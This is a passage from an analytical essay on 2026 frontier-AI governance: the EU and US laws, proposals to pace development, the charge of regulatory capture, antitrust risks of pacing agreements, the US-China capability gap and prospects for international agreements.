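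The European Union's AI Act goes further. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce their risks to society, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice turns these duties into procedures much like those in the companies' frameworks. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. Signatories commit to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This is the closest any of these laws comes to the promise to stop, though each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

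| Law | Duties begin | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Each law binds all large developers in its territory from the same date, but the territories acted one after another. The company practices that became law, publishing and testing, were also the ones companies had found easiest to keep.

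The American penalties are tiny for these companies. A $1 million fine is roughly one eighty-thousandth of what Anthropic raised when it went public. A fine of this size can't outweigh the gain from reaching the market first, although the bad publicity might. In Europe, a company with yearly revenue of $50 billion could face a fine of $1.5 billion, and the European Commission can also order a model off the market.

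A duty to follow its own framework also gives a developer a reason to promise less in it. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California and kept as a voluntary document its Responsible Scaling Policy, which then contained the promise to pause. SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from dropping that promise eight weeks after the law took effect.

### Proposals for a common pace

The attempts at a common rule in 2026 differed mainly in who would enforce it.

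| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would enforce it | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nothing yet | Nobody | A request to the US government |
| White House accord, 29 September | Nothing, but it calls for internal controls and outside audits | Nobody | Signed by six companies |
| Amodei's principles, 30 November | Self-improvement, and capabilities without matching safeguards | Federal regulators | An outline for a law |
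| Altman and Brockman's limits, 30 November | How far AI may surpass people | Not specified | An essay |
| Casar and Sanders's ban | Superintelligence | The federal government | A proposed bill |

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools to slow development rather than for a slowdown, and they disagreed in their comments about who should begin. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor was willing to stop alone. Schulman also hoped the letter would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary, which could matter if the companies are in an assurance game.

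Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. Two weeks earlier, he had dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The companies therefore had little reason to expect him to punish anyone who ignored the accord.

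Amodei's requests to legislators grew in stages. In 2025 he asked for disclosure. In June 2026 he proposed treating AI models like aircraft, with mandatory tests for four dangers and a government power to block a model's release. His essay of 30 November extended that power to training and to use inside the company. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises its five principles, which would apply only to frontier companies:

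- Companies assess risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, and report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models, and regulators can block an unacceptable one.
- Outside evaluators get access similar to an employee's.
- Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. An agency can lengthen the wait.
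- An agency sets capability thresholds that companies may cross only with matching improvements in safety.

Amodei argued that self-regulation isn't enough, because a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public. He gave no values for the thresholds, so it is impossible to say how much the last principle would slow developers down.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the waiting period in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. For example, if each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a company that waits 60 days still does the work that would have taken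 40 days with the new model, so it loses only 20 days per generation.

In September, Amodei had hoped to gain at least one year. If the delay continued to grow at the rate between Gould and Bostock's two results, gaining one year would take a wait of about six months. The agency could in principle impose that wait, but then the agency would be making the important decision, later and under pressure from the companies it regulates.

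The limits Altman and Brockman propose could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the first threshold developers would have to justify crossing should concern whether people can still monitor what a model does. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) adds that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September as a reason for common standards.

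OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is low when a model gives a high probability to the text that actually comes next. If a model gives each correct piece of text a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. But laboratories divide text into pieces of different sizes, which changes the perplexity. If a second model predicts the same text equally well but in pieces twice as large, it gives each correct piece a probability of one in 16, and its perplexity is 16. A rule covering models with a perplexity below 8 would then apply to the first model but not the second, although they are equally good.

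A common test could fix that problem, but Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* describes two others that it wouldn't fix. Perplexity doesn't capture the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, and OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also doesn't specify who would check that developers kept to the limits or what would happen to those that exceeded them, so it is closer to the commitments made in Seoul than to a law.

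Some legislators want to go further than either company. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei considers a pause or ban neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because he thinks it can be safe. Congress had passed neither a ban nor a pacing law by early December, but The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that large Democratic victories in the November midterms made some safety legislation more likely.

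### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics suspect that the companies want a common rule because it would protect them from competition. They see this as regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. David Sacks made this charge the day after Amodei's September essay, in the post that dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces the post. Sacks argued that the two companies are alone at the frontier and already have selfish reasons to slow down, since a damaging cyberattack by one of their models would expose them to huge claims, and customers dislike models that behave unpredictably.

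If Sacks is right about these incentives, the two companies are in the top zone of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the danger to their own profits is enough to rule out universal racing. But that zone doesn't account for harm to everyone else, which a company can ignore if it never has to pay for it.

Constantin (2026) explains in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers product liability to a system of approvals. She adds that strict European liability rules start on 9 December. Liability makes a company take more of the damage it causes into account, but no company can pay for damage that exceeds the value of everything it owns. Even perfect liability would not remove the attraction of winning, which kept the risk in Gan's example well above its level under a common rule.

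The best argument for the capture theory is that a large company can absorb the fixed cost of an audit more easily than a start-up can, as Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), another opinion piece, points out. A $10 million audit, for example, would take 0.05 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $20 billion, and half the revenue of one earning $20 million. Amodei's answer is to exempt smaller companies, but this helps them only while they stay small. A company approaching the frontier would face the full cost just as it began to threaten the leaders.

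The waiting period has the opposite effect. It would apply to models much more capable than earlier ones, so it would mainly slow the leaders. Townhall puts the gap between the best open models and the best closed ones at about four months, and a 90-day wait would let followers use most of that time to catch up. A company that wanted only to protect its position would ask for audits without a waiting period.

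The leak in October 2026 of a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress also gave critics reason to look at what the company did in private. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), an Anthropic lobbyist then promised to revise the draft, including its provisions on whether federal rules would override state laws. A month later Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a company from liability. Mowshowitz agreed with both points. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the capture theory for another reason. He thinks industries usually capture regulators slowly and out of sight, whereas the argument over AI is taking place in public, before voters who distrust the companies.

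Sacks also questioned whether METR, the evaluator Amodei suggested, is independent of Anthropic's investors and staff. A law could reduce that problem by letting the regulator choose and pay the evaluators.

### Why rivals can't simply agree

Antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree on a pace themselves. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, says a court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction of output. If the agreement had no other purpose, the court would probably find it illegal without considering its benefits, including any to safety. If the restriction were part of a genuine collaboration, the court would weigh its benefits against the harm to competition. Companies that jointly paid for safety research but each set their own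 timetable would therefore face much less legal risk. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four paying subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against the companies within a week of Amodei's first essay. They argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They cite the employees' letter from July and the public replies of the other three companies' leaders on 12 September as evidence of an agreement. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself.

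The claim is weak if an agreement requires a definite commitment, because those replies committed the speakers to very different things. But if a court accepted it, a company couldn't safely make even a public promise to slow down if its rivals did, which is the promise that works best in both games between A and B. It could still slow down without discussing it, watch what the others did and respond.

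There is good reason to be suspicious of safety agreements between competitors. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, recalls a cartel in which Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler agreed not to compete on cleaning car exhaust beyond what the law required. The European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in 2021. AI companies that agreed on common safeguards could likewise agree not to exceed them.

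A government can remove the legal risk by granting an exemption or by imposing the rule itself. The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, but the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). One advantage of a statute is that companies can obey it without agreeing with each other.

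### Would China overtake?

An American law would leave Chinese developers free to continue. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, argued in December 2026 that much of their present speed depends on American work. It therefore disputed the common assumption that they would keep that speed and eventually take the lead.

Chinese models are about 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and ChinaTalk estimates that the gap would be about 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't follow American companies closely. The first figure comes mainly from Epoch, a research group that compares public release dates. The true gap may be about two months longer, because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them.

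The second figure is based on computing power. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months if capabilities keep growing with computing power as before. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. ChinaTalk thinks the total benefit of following the leader is somewhat larger. Chinese companies can also buy training data more cheaply a few months later, copy published techniques or steal secrets.

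ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American companies' computing power would shorten their lead but probably not eliminate it. Each step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so giving up a large share of that power would set the companies back by relatively little time. On ChinaTalk's figures, if 16 times the computing power gives a lead of 13 months, and each halving shortens the lead by the same amount, then each halving shortens it by 3.25 months.

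| American computing power compared with Chinese | Lead before following | Lead if following recovers half of it | Lead if following always recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 times | 9.75 months | 4.9 months | 3.25 months |
| 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.25 months | None |

American companies could give up half their computing power and stay ahead under either assumption. If they gave up three-quarters, they would keep half their present lead under one assumption and lose all of it under the other. The evidence on distillation is too scarce to tell which assumption is closer to the truth.

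ChinaTalk is more optimistic about delaying releases. If American companies held each new model back for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might stay the same or grow. The delay would protect the American lead because American companies would keep advancing in private. They would have more time to test each model before release, but the delay wouldn't slow the growth of capabilities, which is what Amodei wanted to pace.

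These estimates would also change if the companies got better at preventing distillation. Anthropic reported early evidence that its new defences had cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. But ChinaTalk points out that these defences mostly hide a model's reasoning, while customers can still see the code it writes and the actions it takes. Chinese companies have copied most in coding, the ability that matters most for automating AI research.

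The analysis is less reassuring about a complete halt. If American companies stopped, Chinese companies could keep learning from the models already released until they caught up, and would need to make their own advances only after that. An American lead also doesn't make a careless Chinese developer safe. If the danger depends on the most reckless competitor, as in Polborn's 2025 model, American restraint would at best delay the danger until China reached the same point.

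Amodei wants to widen the gap by restricting exports, and he supports three bills that would tighten controls on chips and similar technology. The Business Times reported that members of Congress were trying to include such measures in a defence bill that has to pass before the end of 2026. This debate may therefore produce a binding federal rule that restricts China's access to chips before it produces one that restricts any American developer.

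That order could make a later agreement harder. China Daily, a state newspaper, mocked Amodei's September plan as a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The parties to the ozone treaty could lift their trade restrictions on a country outside the treaty if it met the treaty's limits, so that country had something to gain by complying. Amodei proposes to seek coordination on safety while keeping the export controls in place, so China would get no such reward.

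### Agreements between states

Proposals for an international agreement differ in how much states would do first. In his September essay, Amodei left coordination with authoritarian governments to the last of three steps and stressed how hard verification would be, although he wrote that the steps needn't happen strictly in order. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft agreement that begins with a much larger step. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research until development could continue safely, and would track AI chips to check that its members complied.

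A small step can be harder to verify than a large one. Inspectors who know where the chips are can look for any training run above a certain size, but checking that a country's capabilities are growing at an agreed rate requires a measure of capability that both sides trust, and perplexity is not yet such a measure. A halt might be simpler to monitor than a slowdown, though governments would find it far harder to accept. Monitoring a halt would also get harder over time if the countries kept adding chips, as in Gan's model of a pause between two states.

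Gradual and simultaneous reform could both start with a register of large data centres and the number of chips in each. The register would slow nobody down, so neither government would lose ground if the talks then failed, and each would learn something about the other. But it would have to be nearly complete, because a secret site matters more once everyone else has stopped.

The talks between the United States and China had not reached that stage by the autumn. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. Amodei welcomed the channel, but it doesn't limit what either country may build. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963, a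 few weeks before they agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. By then they had been negotiating over testing for almost five years.
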